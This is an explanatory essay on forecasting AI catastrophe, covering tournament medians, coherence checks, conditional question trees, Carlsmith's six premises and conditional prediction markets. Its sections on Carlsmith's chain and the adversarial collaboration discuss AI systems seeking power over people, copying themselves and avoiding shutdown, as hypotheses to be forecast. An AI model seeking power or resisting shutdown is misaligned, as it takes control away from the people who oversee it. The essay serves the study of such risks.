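Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to forecast many linked events. These are their median forecasts for 2100.

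| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

The medians pass the simplest coherence checks. Both groups rate extinction as less likely than catastrophe, and the superforecasters' median for extinction rises from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median suggests that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction 18% of the time according to superforecasters and 25% according to experts. But these are ratios of medians and may not match any participant's view. The medians are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals that Grace and colleagues quote for extinction run from 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for AI experts.

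A harder check is to add up the forecasts for each cause and compare the sum with the forecast for catastrophe from any cause. The superforecasters' medians for separate causes add up to about 8%, including 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, but their median for catastrophe from any cause was 9.05%. If the list of causes were complete, the probability of catastrophe from any cause could not exceed the sum of the probabilities for each cause.

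Overlap between the causes makes the gap slightly larger. A nuclear war that an AI system started might count under both causes, and a century could contain two separate catastrophes. Treating the causes as independent lowers the expected total from 8% to about 7.8%. But causes that had no separate question could easily account for the missing percentage point or so.

Medians can also produce a gap between the sum of the causes and the total, even when every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three people consider two causes that cannot both happen. The first gives AI 9% and nuclear war 1%, the second gives AI 1% and nuclear war 9%, and the third gives each 1%. Their totals are 10%, 10% and 2%. The median for each cause is 1%, so the medians add up to 2%, but the median total is 10%. The tournament's sum is also weaker because the organisers asked about catastrophes from pathogens only in a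 separate survey afterwards, which not everyone completed. They did this because the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. A gap of one point is therefore no evidence that any participant was incoherent, which only the individual forecasts could show.

### Conditional forecasts after the tournament

The follow-up survey also contained the only conditional questions about extinction after AGI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts.

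| Forecast | Superforecasters (78) | Experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AI transforms the economy by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AI transforms the economy by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The first figure for superforecasters is 0.225% rather than 0.38% because it excludes those who skipped the follow-up. Few people skipped it, so the median evidently depends on a small number of forecasters.

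By the product rule, the first two rows imply an upper limit on the probability that AGI arrives by 2070. If P(U) is 0.225% and P(U | B) is 1%, P(B) can be at most 22.5%, so a coherent person with the superforecasters' figures would have to think that AGI probably won't arrive by then. With the experts' figures, the limit is 33%.

Both limits assume that U is the same event in the two rows, but the events differ slightly. Tournament participants were asked about AI causing extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. In the follow-up, they were asked about human extinction, with no cause specified and no definition of the term. Part of the 1% could therefore reflect the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, which would loosen the limit. If some people did not count a few thousand survivors as extinction, the limit would be tighter. A proper test of coherence would need one definition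 of extinction throughout and each participant's own probability that AGI arrives by 2070.

Passing that test would not show which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. This is a reason to be cautious about the superforecasters' low risk estimates, but predicting benchmark scores is a different task from predicting whether powerful AI would kill people.

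### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The tournament's organisers found the largest known effect of question design on an estimate of AI risk in a survey of college graduates. The median probability of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing example odds for rare events such as a lightning strike. The gap in log-odds is 13.6, compared with 1.2 for the Istanbul analysts.

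The second version changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. People may favour whole numbers when answering in percentages, and the examples may have suggested that a rare event should have odds in the millions. Neither median is obviously the public's real belief. Many respondents probably had no stable number in mind before taking the survey.

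Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect could apply to AI researchers, though expertise and practice with numbers may protect them. They also point out that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median probability of extinction (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%). However, people who are already worried may think about it more.

Because of this effect, multiplying a forecast from a survey that asked for percentages by one from a survey that asked for odds could give a result that is wrong by several orders of magnitude, even if each group was consistent within its own format. Limits on answers can also distort forecasts. Metaculus's minimum is 0.1%, so a user who believed the probability was 1 in 15 million would have to enter a number 15,000 times too high.

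### Biological risk with and without AI

Some newer studies build conditions into their main questions. In a 2025 study of biological risk from language models, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on the models, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

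These numbers are easy to compare because the same panel forecast the same outcome. Their coherence depends on what "baseline" means. If 0.3% is an average over all futures, the chance that models reach the virologists' level can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. If it describes only a world without such models, it puts no limit on that chance. The 1.5% is also ambiguous, since it could assume today's safeguards or average over those society might adopt. Question writers need to specify what forecasters should assume about everything the condition leaves out.

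Most of the study's experts expected models to reach this level only after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had. A coherent expert who learned only that this condition had been met would raise their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. In practice, anyone who learns the test result also learns that AI is progressing faster than expected and that no such epidemic has happened yet, so the right update could be larger or smaller.

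### Forecasting how a panel will vote

The institute also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

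These figures are forecasts of the percentage of panel members who would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, even if they are also certain that most members will choose "moderate". The institute corrected its description of the result in December 2025 after readers pointed this out. Vote shares always add up to 100%, so they pass the partition check even though they are not probabilities of the scenarios. The 23% is therefore not a valid value for P(B) in a calculation of risk.

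The scenarios also leave out some futures. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected less still had to treat "slow" as the best match. A co-author of the panel's report, who was not speaking for the institute, defended this in an online discussion as a way to keep the survey short. It works for a rough summary of opinion, but if a forecast of catastrophe were conditional on "slow", the condition would cover both the future it describes and every slower one, and the risk could differ between them.

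A standing panel has an advantage over a platform because its organisers can separate changes of mind from changes in membership. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, which repeated the question in 2026. The organisers can isolate changes of mind by comparing only members who answered both times, a comparison that the Metaculus medians in the Ragnarök chain do not allow.

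## Question trees that break AI catastrophe into linked questions

These surveys and tournaments included questions about AI catastrophe and events that might lead to it, but their organizers seldom planned the questions as one set. The designer of a question tree starts with the outcome and links every other question to it, so that one person's answers combine into a single estimate. Designs differ in how many numbers they require from a forecaster and which futures they leave out.

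### Chains, indicators and networks

A chain is a list of steps that must all happen for the outcome to come about by a particular route. The forecaster gives a probability for the first step, then for each later step assuming all the earlier ones happened, and multiplies these probabilities. If the outcome could also come about by another route, the product is only a lower bound on P(U).

The conditions in an indicator tree are events that would change the forecaster's probability for the outcome, even if the outcome could happen without them. The forecaster gives the probability of the outcome, P(U), once, then gives P(B) and P(U | B) for each condition B. P(U | not B) follows from the law of total probability. But if the forecaster considers each condition separately, the answers don't show how likely they would think the outcome was if two conditions happened together.

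A Bayesian network covers combinations of conditions. The designer draws an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. For each event, the forecaster then fills in a table with one probability for every combination of the events that point to it. Suppose the conditions are automated AI research, a serious accident and strict regulation. Automation affects the chance of an accident, an accident affects the chance of regulation, and automation and regulation affect the chance of catastrophe. The tables need 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 numbers, compared with 15 if every event had an arrow from all the earlier ones. Each missing arrow is an assumption. Leaving out the arrow from automation to regulation, for example, assumes that once the forecaster knows whether an accident happened, also knowing whether research was automated wouldn't change their estimate for regulation.

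| Design | 4 conditions | 6 conditions | 10 conditions | n conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 7 | 11 | n + 1 |
| Indicators considered separately | 9 | 13 | 21 | 2n + 1 |
| Network, at most two arrows into each event | 15 | 23 | 39 | 4n − 1 |
| Network with every possible arrow | 31 | 127 | 2,047 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 |

Any probabilities the forecaster enters in a network's tables will give a coherent result, because the tables define a joint distribution. That result will still be wrong if the designer has left out an arrow that matters.

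### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known chain of premises. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070, caused by such systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their median forecasts.

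| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
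| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The chain helps locate a disagreement. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises together (42% against 21%) but far more optimistic on the last three (0.5% against 25%). Most of the gap concerns whether people would stop the systems in time. The final premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics, explains less of it, because raising the superforecasters' answer to 95% would lift their estimate for the whole chain only to 0.5%.

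Carlsmith was unsure of the 5% estimate. Low and high estimates for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to above 10%. Estimates from twelve reviewers of the argument varied even more, from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Carlsmith also warned that the premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. For example, two people can disagree about the third premise because they interpret "much harder" differently.

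### The multiple-stage objection

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "multiple stage fallacy" for the worry that splitting an event into many steps makes it look unlikely whatever the facts. Carlsmith discusses three ways this could happen. People may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps had happened. They may avoid giving very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the product. And the outcome may happen by a route the chain leaves out.

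A short calculation shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability. Three steps towards catastrophe each have an 80% chance if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. On its own, each step has a 50% chance. But once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second step to 68%. Once both have happened, the chance of the third is 76%. The correct product is 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76, or 26%. A forecaster who doesn't update gives each step 50% and gets 12.5%. With six steps, the correct answer is 13% and the forecaster's is 1.6%, too low by a factor of eight.

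Smaller errors also compound. If Carlsmith had raised his probabilities for the second through fifth premises by ten percentage points each, the product would have doubled to 10.4%. Lowering them by ten points each would have cut it to 2.1%. Errors can therefore raise or lower the estimate, but the objection is that they tend to go in the same direction.

Someone who is reluctant to give high probabilities will understate the risk in a chain of things that must go wrong and overstate it in a chain of things that must go right. Some reviewers thought it more natural to list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs six things and each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the risk is 47%.

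Carlsmith's main reply is that a direct estimate has its own bias, because it can hide how many things must happen together. Some outcomes do need many steps. In the online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem. The report's appendix includes a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. It also restates both versions in positive terms, but each positive probability is 100% minus the negative one, so the results had to agree. The three-premise version is a better check, though Carlsmith concedes that long familiarity with the six premises limits its value.

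Carlsmith accepts the objection about missing routes. Systems might seize power even if they never looked attractive to use, or somebody might build them out of curiosity rather than for gain. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases, which amounts to a 1% to 2% risk of catastrophe in the futures where at least one premise fails. That adjustment covers only AI systems that seek power, so it excludes other risks such as people misusing AI.

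The superforecasters' answers give only ambiguous support for the objection. Asked directly for the chance that all six premises are true, they gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their median answers for the six premises. Missing routes can't explain the gap, because both figures assume the same six premises. But the six medians may come from different people, which alone can produce such a gap. The direct estimate could also be too high, since people tend to overestimate the probability of a plausible story. The right comparison is between each person's direct estimate and the product of that person's own answers, and Good Judgment's survey included a question about this comparison.

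Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for every premise and an overall estimate. Eight of the overall estimates are close to the product of that reviewer's premise probabilities, probably because the reviewers calculated them that way. The ninth reviewer, who had raised the multiple-stage worry, gave 65% overall, although the premise probabilities multiply to 44%.

### From 24 interviews to a shortlist of questions

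*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest study of indicator trees. It used the same outcome as lbiii's Metaculus question, AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Thirteen of the experts put the risk above 10%, so the group was more worried than AI experts in general.

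Each interview began with the person's own P(U). The interviewer then asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 that would greatly raise that number. The person chose the best one and said what P(U) would become if it happened. Most interviews then repeated this for 2050 and 2070, assuming the earlier events had happened. These dates worked poorly for people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. The researchers later regretted not asking for P(B), without which nobody could check whether an answer was coherent.

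Interviewees could earn $1,000 for one of the best questions, but they didn't have to word their questions precisely. A separate team turned their ideas into 75 questions. For each one, the team considered how it might resolve Yes if the feared event didn't happen, or No if it did, and adjusted thresholds that made either answer too certain. One expert's idea that AI might lock people out of "control of their own destiny" became the question about administrative disempowerment that later appeared on Manifold. Its tests include whether AI systems in one country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

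Answering 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five of the researchers' colleagues ranked the questions on behalf of busy experts whose views they knew well. The researchers used the results to shortlist 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from Metaculus. As a check, the shortlist included two interview questions drawn at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half.

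The stand-ins did badly on the 2030 questions, where their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the real experts' ratings. One of the two random questions, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the experts' questions for that year. The stand-ins did moderately well on the later questions. Only four to six experts rated each question, so the size of the failure is uncertain, but the result is a warning against letting people answer for a group they believe they understand.

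### How much a question is worth

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used the value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to move their probability of the outcome. A condition scores highly only if it has a real chance of happening and would change P(U) substantially. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

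D(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(B) × D(P(U | B), P(U)) + P(not B) × D(P(U | not B), P(U))

This is also the number of points the forecaster expects to gain on U, under the logarithmic score, by first learning whether B happened. The largest expected gain comes from learning U itself and equals −q ln(q) − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q = P(U). McCaslin and colleagues report the value of information as a percentage of that maximum, so that people with very low estimates can be compared with everyone else.

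In the first section's example, P(B) is 60%, P(U) is 8%, and the two conditional forecasts are 10% and 5%. The divergence is 0.0025 if B happens and 0.0070 if it does not, so

VOI = 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0070 = 0.0043

The maximum for a P(U) of 8% is 0.279, so learning whether AI research becomes automated is worth 1.5% of learning whether the catastrophe happens. The value is low because the catastrophe is unlikely under either answer, even though one answer implies twice the risk of the other.

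In the main survey, the eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and eleven experts each answered three or six of these questions, chosen at random. The average P(U) was 0.25% among superforecasters and 16.8% among experts. The superforecasters later rated two more questions from the interviews and eight from platforms, bringing the totals to 13 interview questions and ten popular platform questions.

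Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions, they were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been chance (p = .10).

The comparison favours the interviews in one respect, because the researchers picked most of the interview questions for scoring well in the first round but picked the platform questions for popularity. The two interview questions chosen at random from the bottom half averaged 0.14% of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.12% for the ten platform questions. So the advantage seems to come from interviewing experts and then discarding most of their suggestions, and platforms might gain a lot just by filtering the questions they already have.

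### What would change each group's mind

The table shows the average answers for six of the questions. Relative risk is P(U | B) divided by P(U), so a value of 2 means the condition would double the forecaster's estimate.

| Condition | Superforecasters: P(B), relative risk, share of maximum VOI | Experts: the same |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6%, 23.2, 6.3% | not asked |
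| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16%, 13.4, 3.6% | 37%, 1.9, 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38%, 2.4, 1.6% | 54%, 1.4, 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 39%, 1.9, 1.4% | 25%, 0.8, 0.2% |
| High AI investment but poor safety by 2070 | 38%, 1.3, 0.5% | 19%, 4.2, 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 34%, 0.8, 0.4% | 46%, 1.5, 14.7% |

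Superforecasters mostly valued signs of concrete harm, while experts put more weight on alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Because so few people took part, no difference between individual questions within a group was statistically significant.

The question in the last row also has a wording problem. It resolves Yes if no AI system is both highly capable and aligned, which includes a world with no AGI. The superforecasters may have had that world in mind, since the condition lowered their estimate. The experts probably pictured an unaligned AGI, and they raised theirs. A condition that begins with "no" often covers two very different futures, and forecasters can answer coherently about either one.

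Forecasters can also disagree about what a condition would cause. Will Aldred, who wrote the Metaculus question on extinction after AGI, asked why the experts thought administrative disempowerment would nearly double the risk, when it might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that few experts had answered, and that they might not expect such an event to provoke a useful response. In another of its studies, many of the same experts said that a series of increasingly deadly accidents would lower their estimates. P(U | B) has to include both what the condition shows about how dangerous AI is and how it affects what people do next.

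### Coherent answers, incoherent averages

McCaslin and colleagues built a coherence check into the survey. After each question, the software tested whether P(U) was at least P(B) × P(U | B), the lower bound from the product rule. If not, it asked the forecaster to revise. If the revised answers also failed, the researchers followed up after the survey. Forecasters often struggled with the check at first, although the eight superforecasters among them had already spent weeks discussing AI risk.

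The check worked on individuals, but the published averages still break the same rule. If B multiplies a person's P(U) by r, the lower bound becomes

P(U) ≥ P(B) × r × P(U), and therefore P(B) ≤ 1 / r

For administrative disempowerment, a relative risk of 13.4 requires P(B) to be below 7.5%, but the superforecasters' average P(B) was 16%. For the deadly disaster with an ineffective response, a relative risk of 23.2 requires P(B) to be at most 4.3%, but the average was 6%.

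One forecaster caused the first discrepancy. This person gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise P(U) from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers are coherent, because a condition with a relative risk of 100 can have a probability of up to 1%. The other seven gave the condition an average chance of 18% and, on average, would hardly have changed P(U). Averaging the relative risks gives 13.4, which isn't close to any forecaster's view. Multiplying this by the average P(B) combines a relative risk that comes mostly from one forecaster with a probability that comes mostly from the other seven.

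The same person also accounts for most of this question's average value of information. The formula gives this forecaster 25% of the maximum for the question, and without that answer the average falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%. The interview questions for 2030 would then be roughly six times as informative as the platform questions, instead of nine. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because one outlier among eight people might represent a real minority in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it means a few more participants could change the ranking a great deal.

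### Asking about all sixteen combinations

Answers about separate conditions don't establish the risk if several occur, and multiplying the relative risks can give impossible results. The superforecasters' average relative risks for administrative disempowerment, cheap pathogens, a deadly disaster and a power-seeking AI multiply to more than 1,400, which would raise a P(U) of 0.25% to over 350%. The conditions overlap as evidence, so multiplying them counts some evidence twice, and the extreme averages come from only a few people.

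McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of the four conditions happening or not. Seven people answered, between February and May 2024. For each combination, they estimated its probability and P(U) assuming it occurred, with the 16 combination probabilities adding up to 100%. A spreadsheet multiplied each pair and added up the results to show each person the overall P(U) their answers implied. This is the largest design in the table at the start of this section, requiring 31 independent numbers for only four conditions.

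If all four conditions happened, the group's estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting value, not 1,400 times. If none happened, it would fall to 0.3 times its starting value. In a simplified tree with two conditions, the chance of both cheap pathogens and a deadly disaster was 2.8%, and P(U) if both happened was 6.2%.

The group's overall P(U) was 0.94%, almost four times the 0.25% from the main survey. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of news about AI or the exercise itself. Those changes alone would raise the average to at most about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably arose because the researchers averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the conditional forecasts. This produces the same kind of gap as averaging Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's answers question by question.

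Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a simpler, public version with questions on the outcome, four of the study's most informative conditions, and a conditional pair for each condition. Each pair, together with the forecast for its condition, implies a value of P(U), so readers can check the direct forecast in four ways. The series has no questions about combinations of conditions, and nothing ensures that the same people answer every question.

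### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The institute had already tried to use conditional questions to explain why people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. All the worried participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Eight superforecasters took part in both this study and the one on conditional trees, so the two are not independent.

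The debate did little to bring the sides together. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the arguments were not why they changed their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

One of the best conditions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory. If there were no such finding by 2030, the worried group would be somewhat reassured. Apart from this question, the worried group's strongest conditions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about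 lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which feature heavily in public debate, would change neither side's estimates much.

Even this condition would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents. One reason to expect small reductions is that a condition can bring two coherent people closer, on average, only if they disagree about how likely it is. If they agree on the probability of a condition B, the law of total probability implies that the average gap between them after B resolves can't be smaller than the gap today.

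So events due before 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. Longer-term expectations account for more of it. Both sides thought that AI able to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas would probably arrive by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. A tree that ends in 2100 therefore makes a disagreement about timing look like one about whether AI is dangerous.

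The researchers also didn't ask how the conditions were correlated. They point out that AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI in a world where METR finds power-seeking AI. They therefore can't simply add up the small effects of separate conditions or tell how participants would respond if several conditions resolved together.

### Whose tree?

In both studies, people rated conditions that somebody else had written. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that this can distort their views, because people divide the world up differently. In its example, Arjun thinks the government's performance in two future crises depends on a single factor, institutional competence, so once he knows how the first crisis went, he learns almost nothing from the second. Bernice thinks the two crises are unrelated, so both matter to her. If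 a designer gives them the same tree and considers each condition separately, Arjun's answers will count the same evidence twice, but merging the crises into one condition would remove a distinction Bernice needs.

The essay suggests that two people each build their own tree and then forecast on the other's. This would show whether they disagree about how likely a condition is, how much it matters, or how the conditions are related. The results from the experts' stand-ins support the idea, since even close colleagues couldn't reliably tell which conditions the experts would find informative.

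The essay's approach to incoherence is less convincing. It lets contradictory answers stand, treating them as a sign that thinking about a condition has changed the person's mind. But rethinking P(U) is different from learning whether B happened. Suppose a person starts with a P(U) of 10%, thinks about B, and then says 13% whether or not B happens. Learning whether B happened wouldn't change this new forecast, yet the formula gives B 1.4% of the maximum value of information, as much as the superforecasters gave the question about pathogens. The person should first change P(U) to 13%, and the score then correctly falls to zero.

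Separate trees also make it harder to combine people's forecasts. A group can still pool P(U), because every tree ends in the same outcome, but it can pool a conditional forecast only from the people who considered that condition. Asking everyone to make forecasts for a few shared conditions, after they have built their own trees, would keep some of the advantages of both separate and shared trees. But it would add work to a method that already took more than 20 interviews, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them.

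## How conditional markets work and what their prices mean

People who answer a question tree state their conditional probabilities directly. A market can produce these probabilities from trades, and traders can profit by correcting incoherent prices. How well this works depends on what traders can buy, how soon they get their money back and how likely the condition is. Even a coherent price is only a forecast of what will happen if the condition occurs, not an estimate of what the condition would cause.

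### Three ways to bet on U given B

The called-off bet from the first section is the most direct design. In that section's example, where P(B) is 60% and P(U | B) is 10%, a trader buys a ticket for $10. The ticket pays $100 if both B and U happen, and the trader gets the $10 back if B does not happen.

Conditional tokens produce the same bet without a refund rule. The trader splits a $10 deposit into ten "if B" tokens, which each pay $1 if B happens, and ten "if not B" tokens, which each pay $1 if it does not. The trader then exchanges the "if B" tokens for 100 tokens that each pay $1 if B and U both happen, and keeps the "if not B" tokens, which return the $10 if B does not happen. Each of the 100 tokens costs a tenth of an "if B" token, and that price is P(U | B).

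An exchange can also list two ordinary contracts, one on B and one on "U and B". Dividing the price of the second by the price of the first gives the forecast of U given B. If each contract pays $100 and the prices are $60 for B and $6 for "U and B", the forecast is 10%. To bet on U given B, a trader buys one "U and B" contract for $6 and sells a tenth of a B contract, also for $6.

| What happens | Called-off bet | Conditional tokens | Separate contracts |
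|---|---|---|---|
| B and U | $100 − $10 = +$90 | $100 − $10 = +$90 | $94 − $4 = +$90 |
| B, no U | −$10 | −$10 | −$6 − $4 = −$10 |
| No B | $10 − $10 = $0 | $10 − $10 = $0 | −$6 + $6 = $0 |

The payoffs are identical, so the designs differ mainly in what keeps their prices coherent. Called-off bets and separate contracts each trade in their own order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, and their prices stay coherent only if traders exploit the gaps between them. Tokens also rely on traders, but make the trades quicker. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) describes how this works on Polymarket, which builds ordinary yes-or-no contracts from tokens. Anyone can split $1 into a Yes token and a No token, merge a complete pair back into $1, or redeem the winning token after the question resolves. If a pair cost 97 cents, a trader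 could buy it, merge it and make 3 cents immediately.

### A market maker that prices every combination

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that is coherent by construction. Traders deal with an automated market maker instead of each other, and it quotes a price for every combination of events. The example has four combinations: both events, B alone, U alone and neither. Let q₁ to qₙ be the numbers of $1 shares that traders have bought in each of n combinations. The market maker uses the cost function

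C = b × ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

and charges for each trade the amount by which it raises C. The current price of a share in combination i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

These prices always add up to 1, so they form a single probability distribution. The price of B is the sum of the prices of the combinations that include B, and dividing the price of "U and B" by the price of B gives P(U | B). The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the prices.

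The sponsor also covers the market maker's losses. If all the combinations start at the same price, the maximum loss is b × ln(n), or $139 for four combinations when b is $100. If they start at different prices, the market maker can lose up to b × ln(1/p), where p is the starting price of the combination that occurs. Starting "U alone" at 2% raises the possible loss to $391, and starting it at 0.1% raises it to $691. The sponsor of a market on a rare catastrophe therefore risks larger losses if the market opens at realistic prices than if it opens at equal ones.

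Suppose the market opens with the example's probabilities and a trader thinks P(U | B) should be 20%, not 10%. The trader buys "both" and sells "B alone" until their prices move from 6% and 54% to 12% and 48%. The trader's final gain is the improvement in the logarithmic score, which is b times the natural logarithm of the new probability of the outcome that occurs divided by its old probability. With b at $100, the trader gains $69 if both events happen, loses $12 if only B does, and breaks even if B doesn't happen, so this is another called-off bet. The trade leaves P(B) at 60% but raises P(U) from 8% to 14%, although nobody traded on U directly.

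Metaculus, by contrast, scores only the branch that occurs and computes every forecast separately. When Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs, one example was whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. The community gave this a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% of the search market and 44% if it did not. If forecasters had put the unconditional probability at 30%, outside the 44% to 56% range that the pair allows, no rule would have adjusted any of the three forecasts.

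### Too many combinations

The logarithmic market maker is easy to run for two events, but running it exactly becomes impractical when there are many. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParlayMarket* that n yes-or-no events have 2ⁿ combined outcomes, which is more than a billion for 30 events. To price one event exactly, the market maker has to add up every combination in which that event happens. This problem is #P-hard, so computer scientists believe it has no fast general solution.

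Rana and colleagues also warn that a simple combinatorial market maker could lose sums that grow exponentially with the number of events, which is true if a separate market maker runs each possible contract. The main obstacle to using a single logarithmic market maker for all the combinations is computation. If it starts from equal prices, it can lose at most b × n × ln(2) on n events, or about $2,100 for 30 events when b is $100.

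Bayesian networks, which the previous section described as a way to design question trees, can avoid this problem because the market maker stores a table for each event instead of a price for each combination. But if the network has no arrow between automation and regulation, a bet on the two together may create a dependence that the tables cannot represent. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) shows which contracts preserve the network's structure. Even a very basic set of contracts does so only if the network is decomposable, which roughly means that it breaks into overlapping clusters with no open loops between them.

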